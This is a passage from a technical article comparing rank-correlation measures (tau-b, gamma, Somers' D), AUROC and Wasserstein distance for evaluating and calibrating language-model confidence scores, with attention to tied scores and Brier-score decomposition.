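Denuit, Mesfioui and Trufin (2016), in *Bounds on Concordance-Based Validation Statistics in Regression Models for Binary Responses*, prove the corresponding bound for tau-a. For a continuous score, tau-a cannot exceed 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. When no scores are tied, tau-b is tau-a divided by √(2p(1 − p)), so dividing the bound by the same quantity gives the ceiling in the table. They warn that "a relatively small value may in fact strongly support the fitted model". For example, they would call a tau-a above 0.08 large when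 p is 0.05, and one above 0.15 large when p is 0.1. These thresholds are equivalent to tau-b values of 0.26 and 0.35, and both correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92.

They also derive an exact bound for scores with ties. In the running example, perfect separation would require the six correct outputs to have the six highest scores, but the sixth- and seventh-highest scores are both 0.70. At least one of the 24 pairs with different labels must therefore be tied or discordant, so P − Q can be at most 23. The highest tau-b possible with these scores is 23/31.37 = 0.733, and the actual value of 0.414 is 57% of that. The maximum can be higher with other patterns of ties, and tau-b can reach 1 when the score has only two values.

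A tau-a value can be low even relative to its ceiling. *Concordance-Based Predictive Measures in Regression Models for Discrete Responses* (2019), a follow-up by the same three researchers, predicted how many claims the holders of 124,524 car insurance policies would file in a year. Because 88.5% of the policies had no claims, tau-a could not exceed 0.205 even for a continuous score, and they argue that analysts should compare tau-a with this figure instead of with 1. Their most detailed model had a tau-a of 0.036, or 17% of the ceiling, so its predictions were weak even when judged against the ceiling. For a yes-or-no outcome, 17% of the ceiling would mean an AUROC of about 0.59.

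### Comparing models with different accuracy

Dividing tau-b by its ceiling and rearranging gives a conversion for large samples with few tied scores:

AUROC ≈ ½ + tau-b / (2 · √(2p(1 − p))).

If there are many ties, √(m · k/(T − Ts)) should replace √(2p(1 − p)).

*Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) gives the equivalent conversion for tau-a, AUROC = ½ + |tau-a/(4p(1 − p))|. The absolute value follows a convention that AUROC is never below ½, which makes sense for a medical marker that can be read in either direction. It should be dropped for a confidence score, because otherwise a score that is higher on errors, like Qwen2.5-Math's confidence on SVAMP, would appear to work.

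The program repair results of Lin and colleagues show how much the conversion can matter. Their 14 models had exact-match accuracies from 13.6% to 40.5%, and tau-b for the minimum token probability ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. The table converts the lowest and highest tau-b values at both the lowest and highest accuracy, ignoring ties.

| Tau-b | AUROC if 13.6% are correct | AUROC if 40.5% are correct |
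|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

A tau-b of 0.45 could therefore mean nearly perfect separation or merely good separation, depending on the model's accuracy. The order of two models can even change. A model with 40.5% accuracy and a tau-b of 0.30 has an AUROC of 0.72, which is lower than the 0.77 of a model with 13.6% accuracy and a tau-b of 0.26. **Tau-b values from models with different accuracy should be converted to AUROC before anyone compares them.**

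How much the conversion matters also depends on the correctness label. Under edit progress, the same 14 models were correct on 35.1% to 66.8% of the bugs. Over that range, the ceiling varies only from 0.67 to 0.71, so the models' tau-b values can be compared almost directly. Under exact match, the ceiling varies more, from 0.48 to 0.69.

Comparing tau-b values under different labels is riskier still, even for a single model. Qwen2.5-72B's fixes for the 1,041 security vulnerabilities form 541,320 pairs. About 39 fixes are correct by exact match, so only about 7% of the pairs contain one correct and one incorrect fix, and the highest possible tau-b is 0.27. The maximum is 0.52 when the label is based on edit progress and 0.65 when it is based on checks passed. A tau-b of 0.25 would be close to perfect under exact match but mediocre under checks passed, although the fixes and their confidence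 scores are the same.

Other correlations between a score and a yes-or-no outcome also depend on how common the outcome is. Dey and Zipunnikov assume that the outcome depends on whether a hidden continuous variable passes a cut-off, and they estimate the correlation between that variable and the score, assuming the two are jointly normal after suitable rescaling. At an AUROC of 0.80, this correlation falls from 0.6 when half the cases are positive to 0.4 when 1% are, while tau-b falls from 0.42 to 0.08.

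This dependence on accuracy is reasonable for a correlation between two orderings. If nearly all outputs have the same label, the label gives little information about how to order the whole set, so the correlation can be low. But someone choosing a confidence score wants to know how well it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, and for that purpose the effect of accuracy is unwanted.

### What tau-b ignores

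Tau-b uses only order, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing change of scale. Denuit and colleagues prove this for the underlying probability of concordance, and it also holds for tau-b because such a change neither creates nor removes ties. Doubling the log-odds of the ten scores or squeezing them into a narrow range changed W1, but both leave tau-b at 0.414. A developer therefore cannot inflate tau-b by stretching the scale.

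Unlike W1, tau-b also responds correctly to the confident error. When the score of output 4 rises from 0.90 to 1.00, tau-b falls from 0.414 to 0.280, because an error now scores above all six correct outputs. However, tau-b would also fall to 0.280 if output 4 scored only 0.951, which is enough to put it above output 1. Once an error has the highest score, raising that score further doesn't change tau-b.

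Conversely, tiny differences in score can count as much as large ones. Output 8 is correct and scores 0.60, and the next score below it is 0.50, for an incorrect output. Lowering output 8's score to 0.51 leaves tau-b at 0.414, because no pair changes order. Lowering it by another 0.02, to 0.49, makes one concordant pair discordant and reduces tau-b to 0.351. W1 falls from 0.183 to 0.168 in the first step and only to 0.165 in the second. If many outputs have nearly equal scores, slight variations unrelated to correctness, such as rounding in the model's arithmetic, can change tau-b noticeably.

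## How should tied confidence values be handled?

If a correct and an incorrect output both score 0.90, a rank correlation can count that pair as a failure, as half a success or not at all. This choice can change the result more than switching from one confidence score to another. For the ten outputs of the running example, six established coefficients range from 0.289 to 0.619, even though all of them use the same pairs.

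### Ties in the label and ties in the score

Ties in the label are unavoidable because it has only two values. Ties in the score depend on the method that produced it, and a different method might have avoided them. The 45 pairs in the running example divide as follows.

| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Concordant | 17 |
| Discordant | 4 |
| Different labels, same score | 3 |
| Same label, different scores | 20 |
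| Same label, same score | 1 |

Confidence scores can tie because they are rounded before being saved, or because they measure agreement among only a few samples and so can take only a few values. The number format can also cause ties. Many language models use bfloat16 to save memory, and this format has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a probability of 0.999 becomes exactly 1.

Stated percentages produce the most ties. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six large models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

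Confidence values also cluster in other measurements from 2026. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values on a set of film reviews and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. It used at most 12 values on any of four datasets. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher.

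Small models can be even more extreme. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95 or higher. AUROC was still between 0.53 and 0.68, but those values depended almost entirely on the few answers with confidences below the top of the scale.

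### Six coefficients for the same pairs

All six coefficients have the same numerator, P − Q, which is 17 − 4 = 13 here. They differ only in the denominator.

| Coefficient | Pairs in the denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | All 45 pairs | 0.289 |
| Tau-b | Geometric mean of the 41 pairs with different scores and the 24 with different labels | 0.414 |
| Tau-c | 25, the most pairs that a two-valued label could order among ten outputs | 0.520 |
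| Somers' D | The 24 pairs with different labels | 0.542 |
| Cureton's rank-biserial | 23, which is 24 minus the ties that no rearrangement of the scores could avoid | 0.565 |
| Gamma | The 21 pairs with different labels and different scores | 0.619 |

Tau-a counts every tied pair as a failure to agree. That makes sense for two complete rankings, but with a correctness label it penalizes the confidence score for 21 pairs that have no right order. Tau-b removes most tied pairs from only one of the two pair counts under its square root, so giving two correct outputs different confidence values can still lower tau-b.

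Stuart's tau-c has the denominator N²/4 when one variable has two values. This is the number of pairs that the label would order if half of the outputs were correct, so tau-c = 4p(1 − p) · (2 · AUROC − 1). Tied scores affect tau-c only through AUROC, but tau-c also depends directly on the share of correct outputs. Perfect separation gives 0.96 in the running example and only 0.36 when 10% of the outputs are correct.

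Somers' D treats a tie between a correct and an incorrect output as a failure to order them. Since Somers' D equals 2 · AUROC − 1, this is the same as giving each tie half a point in AUROC, which is also the average result of breaking ties at random. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, select the lowest-scoring answers for human review. If several answers tie at the cutoff, they choose among them at random and average the results over that choice.

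Goodman and Kruskal's gamma (1954) drops every tied pair. It is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs among those that remain. Using it to describe all the pairs with different labels assumes that the tied pairs, if they could be resolved, would split between concordant and discordant in the same 17 to 4 proportion as the others.

In *Rank-Biserial Correlation*, Cureton (1956) wanted a coefficient for a ranking and a two-valued variable that could always reach 1 and −1. Its denominator is the highest P − Q possible with the given scores, which is 23 here because of the tie at 0.70. The other ties between correct and incorrect outputs still count as failures to separate the two. The coefficient therefore equals tau-b divided by the highest tau-b possible with these scores.

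### Coarser scores can have a higher tau-b

Suppose we replace the ten scores with two values, one for scores above 0.55 and one for scores below it. All six correct outputs get the higher value, but so do two of the four incorrect ones. The new score contains strictly less information than the old one.

| Measure | Original scores | Above or below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| Somers' D | 0.542 | 0.500 |
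| Tau-a | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| Tau-c | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Tau-b | 0.414 | 0.612 |
| Cureton's rank-biserial | 0.565 | 1.000 |
| Gamma | 0.619 | 1.000 |

AUROC, Somers' D, tau-a and tau-c all fall slightly, while tau-b rises by almost half. The numerator of tau-b hardly changes, because the new score has 12 concordant pairs and no discordant ones. But the number of pairs with different scores drops from 41 to 16, so the denominator falls from 31.4 to 19.6. Of the 25 pairs that become tied, 16 have the same label. Score differences within same-label pairs can only lower tau-b, so removing them raises it.

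Tau-b is the product of 2 · AUROC − 1, which coarsening reduces from 0.542 to 0.500, and √(m · k/(T − Ts)), which it increases from 0.765 to 1.225, so tau-b rises overall. A score with one value for every correct output and a lower value for every incorrect one has m · k pairs with different scores, so its tau-b is 1. Ten different scores that also separate the outputs perfectly have a tau-b of only 0.730.

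Coarsening doesn't always have this effect. A cut at 0.85 instead of 0.55 lowers tau-b to 0.250 and AUROC to 0.625. But because it can, tau-b is unsafe for comparing a score with many ties to one with few. In a large sample where half of the outputs are correct, a token probability without ties and with an AUROC of 0.80 has a tau-b of 0.42. A stated confidence that is "high" for 75% of the correct outputs and 25% of the incorrect ones has an AUROC of only 0.75 but a tau-b of 0.50, so someone choosing by tau-b would pick the worse score.

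When the label has only two values, merging confidence scores into ties can inflate tau-b considerably. The usual justification for tau-b doesn't cover this case. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) chose it to compare rankings of language models because it "properly accounts for ties", which they say keeps equal ranks from inflating the correlation. That is reasonable for two rankings with an occasional tie.

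Gamma and Cureton's coefficient both rise to 1, although half of the errors now share the top score with every correct output. Gamma leaves out the 12 tied pairs. Cureton's coefficient also leaves them out, because a score that gives eight of ten outputs the same value cannot do any better. It therefore measures how well a score uses the values it has, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't help someone who has to tell those eight outputs apart.

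The Wasserstein distance needs no rule for ties, since outputs with equal scores add weight at the same point. But coarsening the scores still affects the distance, depending on which values replace the originals. If the two new values are 0 and 1, W1 rises from 0.183 to 0.500.

### Isotonic regression creates ties

Calibration can produce ties even when the raw scores have none. Isotonic regression pools neighbouring scores where the share of correct outputs falls as the score rises, and it gives them all the same value, the average correctness of the pooled outputs.

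| Original scores | Correct outputs | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The fit turns two discordant pairs into ties and leaves all 17 concordant pairs in order. This raises AUROC from 0.771 to 0.813 and tau-b from 0.414 to 0.518. These increases aren't evidence of better separation, because we fitted and evaluated on the same ten labels. On new outputs, the same steps would also tie pairs that the original score ordered correctly, and AUROC could fall.

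Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, describe a similar effect with four items, A to D, whose true values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. A consensus of human judges wrongly ranks C above D but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A model scores the items 12, 22, 29 and 31. Isotonic regression then adjusts these scores to fit the consensus order, and because C must not be below D, both become 30. The one discordant pair is now a tie, and tau rises to 5/6 = 0.83.

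These figures are values of tau-a. Tau-b would rise further, to 5/√(5 · 6) = 0.91, because one of the two counts in its denominator excludes the tied pair. Yet the adjusted scores correctly order the same five pairs that the consensus did. The model's original scores ordered all six pairs correctly, so the adjustment made its ranking worse. Xie and colleagues fit scores to a ranking instead of to correctness labels, which they note isn't calibration in the usual sense, but pooling creates ties in the same way in both cases.

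### The debate over gamma in psychology

Psychologists have argued about ties since the 1980s because they study whether the answers people rate with more confidence are more often correct, which they call resolution. Nelson argued in 1984 that gamma was the best measure of resolution. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) recounts his three main reasons: gamma assumes nothing about the ratings except their order, it can reach 1 under most circumstances, and it works for tables of different sizes. Masson and Rotello examined 64 articles on metacognition from 2000 to 2008 and found that half had followed his advice.

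Masson and Rotello (2009) showed that gamma depends on response bias, a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Two people who are equally good at sensing when they are right can have different gammas because one gives high ratings more often. *How to measure metacognition* makes the same criticism of phi, the Pearson correlation between two binary variables. Tau-b equals phi when the score has only two values, so the criticism also applies to tau-b.

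Language models that overuse the top of the scale are an extreme case. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives 90 answers a confidence of 100. The other ten get a confidence of 90, and all ten are wrong. Gamma is 1, because a correct answer never scores below an incorrect one. But 20 of the 30 errors have the same top score as every correct answer, so AUROC is only 0.67.

Higham and Higham give another example, in which a hypothetical person predicts how likely they are to recall each of 50 words and then recalls 30 of them. Only the number of bins used to group the same predictions changes. We can also compute tau-b and AUROC from their counts.

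| Number of bins | Gamma | Tau-b | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.648 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.674 | 0.930 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.674 | 0.842 |

Gamma rises as the bins become coarser, although each merger discards information. Tau-b also rises at first, while AUROC falls throughout.

"New Improved Gamma: Enhancing the Accuracy of Goodman–Kruskal's Gamma Using ROC Curves" proposes estimating gamma as 2 · AUROC − 1, with straight lines between the points of the ROC curve. Straight lines count each tie between a correct and an incorrect answer as half a point, so the improved gamma equals Somers' D. The paper tests this estimate in 36 simulations where people had a continuous sense of being right but had to report it on a scale of 6, 10 or 101 points. The usual gamma tended to overestimate how well the underlying sense separated right from wrong answers. The new estimate tended to underestimate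 it, but was closer in 31 of the 36 simulations.

Four of the five exceptions combined mostly high ratings with unequal spreads for correct and incorrect answers. Language models also tend to give high ratings, so Somers' D may understate how well their stated confidence would separate correct from incorrect answers on a finer scale. Nelson also objected that areas under ROC curves vary too much when each person answers only a dozen or two questions. When Higham and Higham repeated the simulations with 20 items per person, neither estimate was consistently more variable.

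*Goodman–Kruskal gamma and Dimension-Corrected Gamma in Educational Measurement Settings* recommends gamma for relating a right-or-wrong test item to a total score, partly because gamma detects a perfect underlying association no matter how many pairs are tied. This is useful if ties hide a real order that the researcher wants to know about, but it is a disadvantage if someone must act on the scores as they are.

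We can sometimes break ties in a language model's stated confidence by using its token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probabilities that Qwen3-32B assigned to the digits of its stated confidence to compute an average. If a model writes 95 but gives some probability to 85, the average is a little lower than 95. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227, depending on the dataset, but average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Breaking the ties therefore improved the separation between correct and incorrect outputs only slightly, and left it well short of the near-perfect separation that gamma can suggest.

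A scale with more values isn't always better. Dai and Wang found that all six of their models separated correct from incorrect answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. They used a measure from signal detection theory that adjusts for how well the model does the task. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst of the five scales they tried.

### When a tie is the right answer

Researchers in machine translation have the opposite concern. They judge automatic metrics, programs that score translations, by how well the scores agree with human raters' scores. Raters often give two translations the same score, for example because neither contains an error. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag argued in *Ties Matter* (2023) that a metric should get credit for predicting such a tie, which Kendall's coefficients don't give it. They proposed counting the share of all pairs that a metric gets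 right, including pairs that both the metric and the rater score as equal. They also fit a margin within which two scores count as tied, because most metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score.

The annual WMT competition for translation metrics adopted this approach. Perrella and colleagues then found in 2024 that the competition's evaluation method favoured metrics with continuous scores over those with few values. Tau-b is still used in the field. For instance, *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) uses it to test whether a program can rank texts by how hard they are to translate.

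A measure of confidence scores should not give credit for predicted ties. In the running example, the original scores get 18 of 45 pairs right by this standard, while the two-valued version gets 29 right because it gives all six correct outputs the same score. Those ties are desirable in a program that predicts the label itself, but a confidence score should give two correct outputs different values if one of them was more likely to be wrong. Cureton made a similar point when he wrote that the ties in a two-valued variable "do not represent equal measurements".

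### Choosing a coefficient

**If people will use a score as it stands, AUROC with ties counted as half, or equivalently Somers' D, is the best measure.** It should be reported with the number of distinct scores and the share of outputs that have the most common score, because an AUROC of 0.67 can come from a thousand different values or from two. Tau-b is adequate for comparing scores on the same outputs if all of them have few ties. Gamma measures only how often the score is right when it orders a pair, so it means little without the share of pairs it leaves out.

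Requiring a minimum number of distinct values is a poor substitute for these figures. Cacioli rejects any score with fewer than three distinct values before computing anything else. This rule rejects constant scores, but it would also reject a score that was 1 for every correct output and 0 for every incorrect one.

Software often causes confusion because "Kendall's tau" can mean tau-a, tau-b or tau-c. The Python library SciPy returns tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c, while Xie and colleagues use the plain name for the tau-a formula. The statistics package JMP reports gamma, tau-b, tau-c and Somers' D side by side, so it is easy to copy the wrong one. Somers' D also has two versions. In the running example, dividing by the number of pairs with different labels gives 0.542. A program that treats the label as the outcome and the score as its predictor divides by the number of pairs with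 different scores instead, which gives 0.317.

AUROC also depends on how a program draws the curve between tied scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe steps as the default for AUROC, but a curve that moves right before it moves up gives ties no credit. This would lower the AUROC of the running example from 0.771 to 0.708, and that of its two-valued version from 0.750 to 0.500. Straight lines are correct for an ROC curve because accepting a random part of a tied group adds correct and incorrect outputs in a constant proportion.

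Steps are better than straight lines for an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining outputs as a user rejects more of the low-scoring ones. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has rejected everything. A straight line across the top-scoring group climbs towards that point, even though rejecting a random part of the group wouldn't improve the expected accuracy of the rest. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced straight lines with steps, agreement among four samples fell from first to last among five confidence scores, and the area under its curve dropped from 0.808 to 0.683.

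Sorting can also break ties unnoticed. In the running example, accepting the three highest-scoring outputs, with ties left in table order, gives 100% accuracy. But three outputs tie for second and third place, and one of them is incorrect, so choosing among them at random gives an expected accuracy of 78%.

Scores that should be equal can differ in their last decimal places. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Software then treats the tied scores as different. If such errors broke all three ties between correct and incorrect outputs in the running example, tau-b could range from 0.308 to 0.492 and AUROC from 0.708 to 0.833. Rounding the scores to about ten decimal places before the analysis removes most of these false differences.

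Rounding to two decimal places would go too far, because it would also merge scores that really differ, such as 0.996 and 0.999.

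## What can the two measures say about whether a score can be calibrated?

We can calibrate any confidence score by replacing it with the model's overall accuracy, but this removes all separation, as in the constant score of 0.60. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85%, so anyone who reported just accuracy and ECE would have ranked the constant first. But the Brier score got worse, rising from 0.227 to 0.275.

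Lin and colleagues write that high values of W1 and tau-b together indicate "a monotonic, calibratable relationship" between score and correctness, which makes the score more suitable for Platt scaling. Every score is trivially calibratable, so the word needs a stricter meaning. A score is usefully calibratable if a function fitted on labelled outputs can turn it into probabilities that match the accuracy of new outputs and still separate correct from incorrect ones. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much separation remains after calibration.

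AUROC and tau-b depend only on how the score orders the outputs, so they can't show whether the score is already calibrated, as *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) points out for AUROC. But they are well suited to judging what calibration could achieve, because a calibration method can undo any strictly increasing change of scale, and such changes don't affect either measure.

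### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy published a formula that splits the Brier score into separate terms for calibration and separation. Group the outputs by score, so that group j has n_j outputs with score s_j and accuracy a_j. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_j/N)(s_j − a_j)² − Σ (n_j/N)(a_j − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between score and accuracy. The second is discrimination, which is large if accuracy differs a lot between groups. The third is uncertainty, the Brier score from always predicting the overall accuracy p.

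Murphy's formula is uninformative when nearly every output has its own score. Nearly every group then contains one output and has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so discrimination is close to its maximum of p(1 − p) even if the scores are random numbers. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) solves this by using isotonic regression to estimate the accuracy at each score. Miscalibration is then the Brier score of the original scores minus that of the isotonic fit, and discrimination is the Brier score of the constant p minus that of the isotonic fit. Neither can be negative, and both equal Murphy's terms if accuracy never falls as the score rises.

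| Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.60 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Squeezed: 1.00 if correct, 0.98 if not | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.384 |
| Running example | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.240 | 0.202 |

The squeezed score has the worst Brier score in the table, but all of that Brier score is miscalibration, which calibration can remove. Isotonic regression preserves discrimination. Dividing discrimination by uncertainty gives the Brier skill score after calibration, which is 0 for a constant prediction and 1 for perfect predictions. In the running example, the skill score is 0.098/0.240 = 0.41, which is optimistic because the isotonic regression is fitted and evaluated on the same ten labels.

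Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the split to four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger. The European weather centre's forecast had the worst Brier score, 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always predicting the average frequency of rain. Its miscalibration was 0.066, but its discrimination was 0.044, the second highest of the four. Isotonic regression would reduce its Brier score to 0.200, at least on the 92 forecasts used for the fit. Recalibrating all four this way would move it from last place to second.

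Discrimination in this sense is zero only if the isotonic fit is constant. That happens when there is no threshold below which outputs are less accurate than average. Equivalently, at every threshold, the fraction of all correct outputs that score at or below it is at least as large as the same fraction for incorrect outputs. U, the area where the correct outputs are ahead, is then zero. You can't tell this from W1, because W1 is the sum of U and V, the area where the incorrect outputs are ahead. A positive tau-b rules it out, because it implies an AUROC above 0.5, and U can be zero only if AUROC is at most 0.5. **So if tau-b is positive, some separation survives isotonic regression on the same data**, but tau-b doesn't determine how much.

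### Four combinations of W1 and tau-b

What calibration preserves in a score also depends on the method. Besides Platt scaling and isotonic regression, histogram binning is also common. It divides the score's range into bins and replaces each output's score with the accuracy of the outputs in its bin.

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are correct. Half score 0.8, and 80% of those are correct. The other half score 0.4, and 40% of those are correct. This score is perfectly calibrated. We can compress it by changing its values to 0.99 and 0.97, or reverse it by changing them to 0.2 and 0.6. For a score whose relationship to accuracy isn't monotone, we can reuse the earlier case where all correct outputs score 0.5 and the incorrect ones are split between 0.1 and 0.9.

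| Score | W1 | Tau-b | Brier score after Platt scaling | After isotonic regression | After histogram binning (ten equal-width bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.408 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compressed: 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.408 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Not monotone: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Reversed: 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.167 | −0.408 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

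A Brier score of 0.24 means no separation is left. The first row is the only one where all three methods preserve separation. Both measures are fairly high there, which fits the claim by Lin and colleagues.

**Low W1, high tau-b.** The compressed score contains the same information as the two-level one. Isotonic regression gives the same result for both because it depends only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling also works, but its slope has to grow from 4.5 to 90 to make up for the narrower scale, and a penalty on large slopes, which is common in software, can prevent that. For this reason, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) brings the scores to a common scale before applying a penalty. Histogram binning fails because it puts 0.97 and 0.99 in the same bin, although bins with equal numbers of outputs would separate them.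 Lin and colleagues found this combination in their code review task, where averages over all tokens ranked outputs well but had a very low W1. A low W1 with a high tau-b is therefore a reason to rescale the score or change the calibration method rather than reject the score.

In the example with high W1 and tau-b near zero, Platt scaling is useless because correct and incorrect outputs have the same mean score. This makes the fitted slope zero, so every output gets the same probability. The slope can only be positive if correct outputs have the higher mean score, and negative if they have the lower one, because tilting a flat curve slightly upwards improves the fit in the first case and worsens it in the second. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of 0 to outputs scoring 0.1, which are always wrong, but it has to pool the other two groups at 60/80 = 0.75. Histogram binning fully separates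 correct from incorrect outputs, since it can assign a probability of 0 to both the lowest and the highest scores.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) counts this freedom as an advantage of binning, although binning also merges different scores within a bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the monotone constraint. They consider a drop in accuracy at higher scores counterintuitive, note that practitioners routinely dismiss it as an artifact, and argue that the constraint also reduces overfitting. The constraint is sensible when a bin contains a handful of outputs. But if hundreds of high-scoring outputs are mostly wrong, as could happen with widespread misconceptions, it would hide a real drop in accuracy.

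**High W1, negative tau-b.** Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it returns the constant 0.6. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a negative slope and recovers all the separation. Some versions, such as the one in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), allow only positive slopes, so their best fit is nearly flat. Subtracting every score from 1 before calibration would fix the problem for all methods, but it makes sense to first check for swapped labels and confirm the reversal on other outputs.

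### On ranks, W1 is almost the same as AUROC

Two identities clarify what W1 adds to a measure of order. The first uses each output's rank divided by N, where the N outputs are ranked from lowest score to highest and tied outputs share their average rank.

Before we divide by N, the average rank of a correct output has two parts. Its average position among the m correct outputs is (m + 1)/2, and it ranks above k · AUROC incorrect outputs on average, with ties counted as half. For an incorrect output, the two parts are (k + 1)/2 and m · (1 − AUROC). Subtracting one average rank from the other leaves N · (AUROC − ½), so dividing by N gives AUROC − ½. Under stochastic dominance, W1 equals the difference in means, and replacing scores with ranks preserves dominance. Hence

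W1 on ranks = AUROC − ½.

In the running example, the average ranks are 6.58 for correct outputs and 3.88 for incorrect ones. Dividing the difference, 2.71, by 10 gives 0.271, which is 0.5 less than the AUROC of 0.771. Prati and Johari (2026) prove the underlying relation in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, where they show that AUROC is a linear function of the average rank of the positive cases when scores have no ties.

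When neither group's scores stochastically dominate the other's, W1 on ranks can exceed |AUROC − ½|. For the non-monotone score, it is 0.4 although AUROC is 0.5. Raw W1 therefore reflects two things that AUROC doesn't: the spacing of the scores, and differences between the groups that aren't a consistent shift up or down. Calibration replaces the spacing, so much of the information that raw W1 adds no longer applies afterwards. The original spacing still affects the results of Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the scores, and of histogram binning with equal-width bins.

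### After calibration, W1 is the Brier skill score

The second identity applies to a perfectly calibrated score. For any score, the covariance between score and label is

Cov(s, y) = p(1 − p) · (mean score of correct outputs − mean score of incorrect outputs).

If the score is calibrated, a share s of the outputs with score s is correct. The average label at each score then equals the score itself, so Cov(s, y) is simply the variance of the score, Var(s). A calibrated score also satisfies stochastic dominance, as shown earlier, so the difference in means is W1. Therefore

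**W1 = Var(s) / (p(1 − p)).**

Every group's accuracy now equals its score, so in Murphy's formula miscalibration is zero and discrimination is Var(s). W1 is therefore discrimination divided by uncertainty, which is the Brier skill score.

The two-level score has a variance of 0.04, and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so W1 should be 0.04/0.24 = 0.167. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the mean score is 0.667 for correct outputs and 0.500 for incorrect ones. The Brier score is 0.20, which is 16.7% below the 0.24 that a constant score of p would get.

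Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose confidence-weighted accuracy, in which each output counts in proportion to its score. For a calibrated score it equals p + (1 − p) · W1, so W1 is the fraction of the gap between the unweighted accuracy p and 100% that weighting closes. Weighting by the two-level score raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, which closes 16.7% of the gap.

A score must be calibrated for W1 to measure how much of the uncertainty the score removes. Without calibration, W1 depends on the score's units. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, pushing the true probabilities towards 0 or 1 nearly doubled W1 but lowered the Brier skill score from about 0.16 to about −0.29, which means the distorted predictions were worse than a constant prediction.

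AUROC doesn't determine how much that is. A second calibrated score could give a probability of 0 to one sixth of the outputs and 0.72 to the rest. Overall accuracy is again 60% and AUROC is again 0.708, but W1 is 0.30 instead of 0.167, because the second score identifies some of the errors with certainty.

W1 is therefore more useful for comparing confidence scores if we first calibrate each score on one set of labelled outputs and then compute W1 on another. The drawback is that the check then requires fitting. Small calibration errors also make the identity approximate, so it is safer to report the Brier score as well.

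### Neither measure tests the shape of the curve

Platt scaling can preserve the order of the outputs and still give them the wrong probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy a(s) of outputs with score s satisfies

log(a(s)/(1 − a(s))) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)),

where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the scores of correct and incorrect outputs. Platt scaling assumes that the left side is a straight line, ws + β. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) derives this line from two normal distributions with the same variance. Its slope is then the difference between the two means divided by the variance. If the variances differ, the formula gains a term in s², and the line becomes a parabola. Berta and colleagues note that the scores don't have to be normal, as many other pairs of distributions also produce a straight line.

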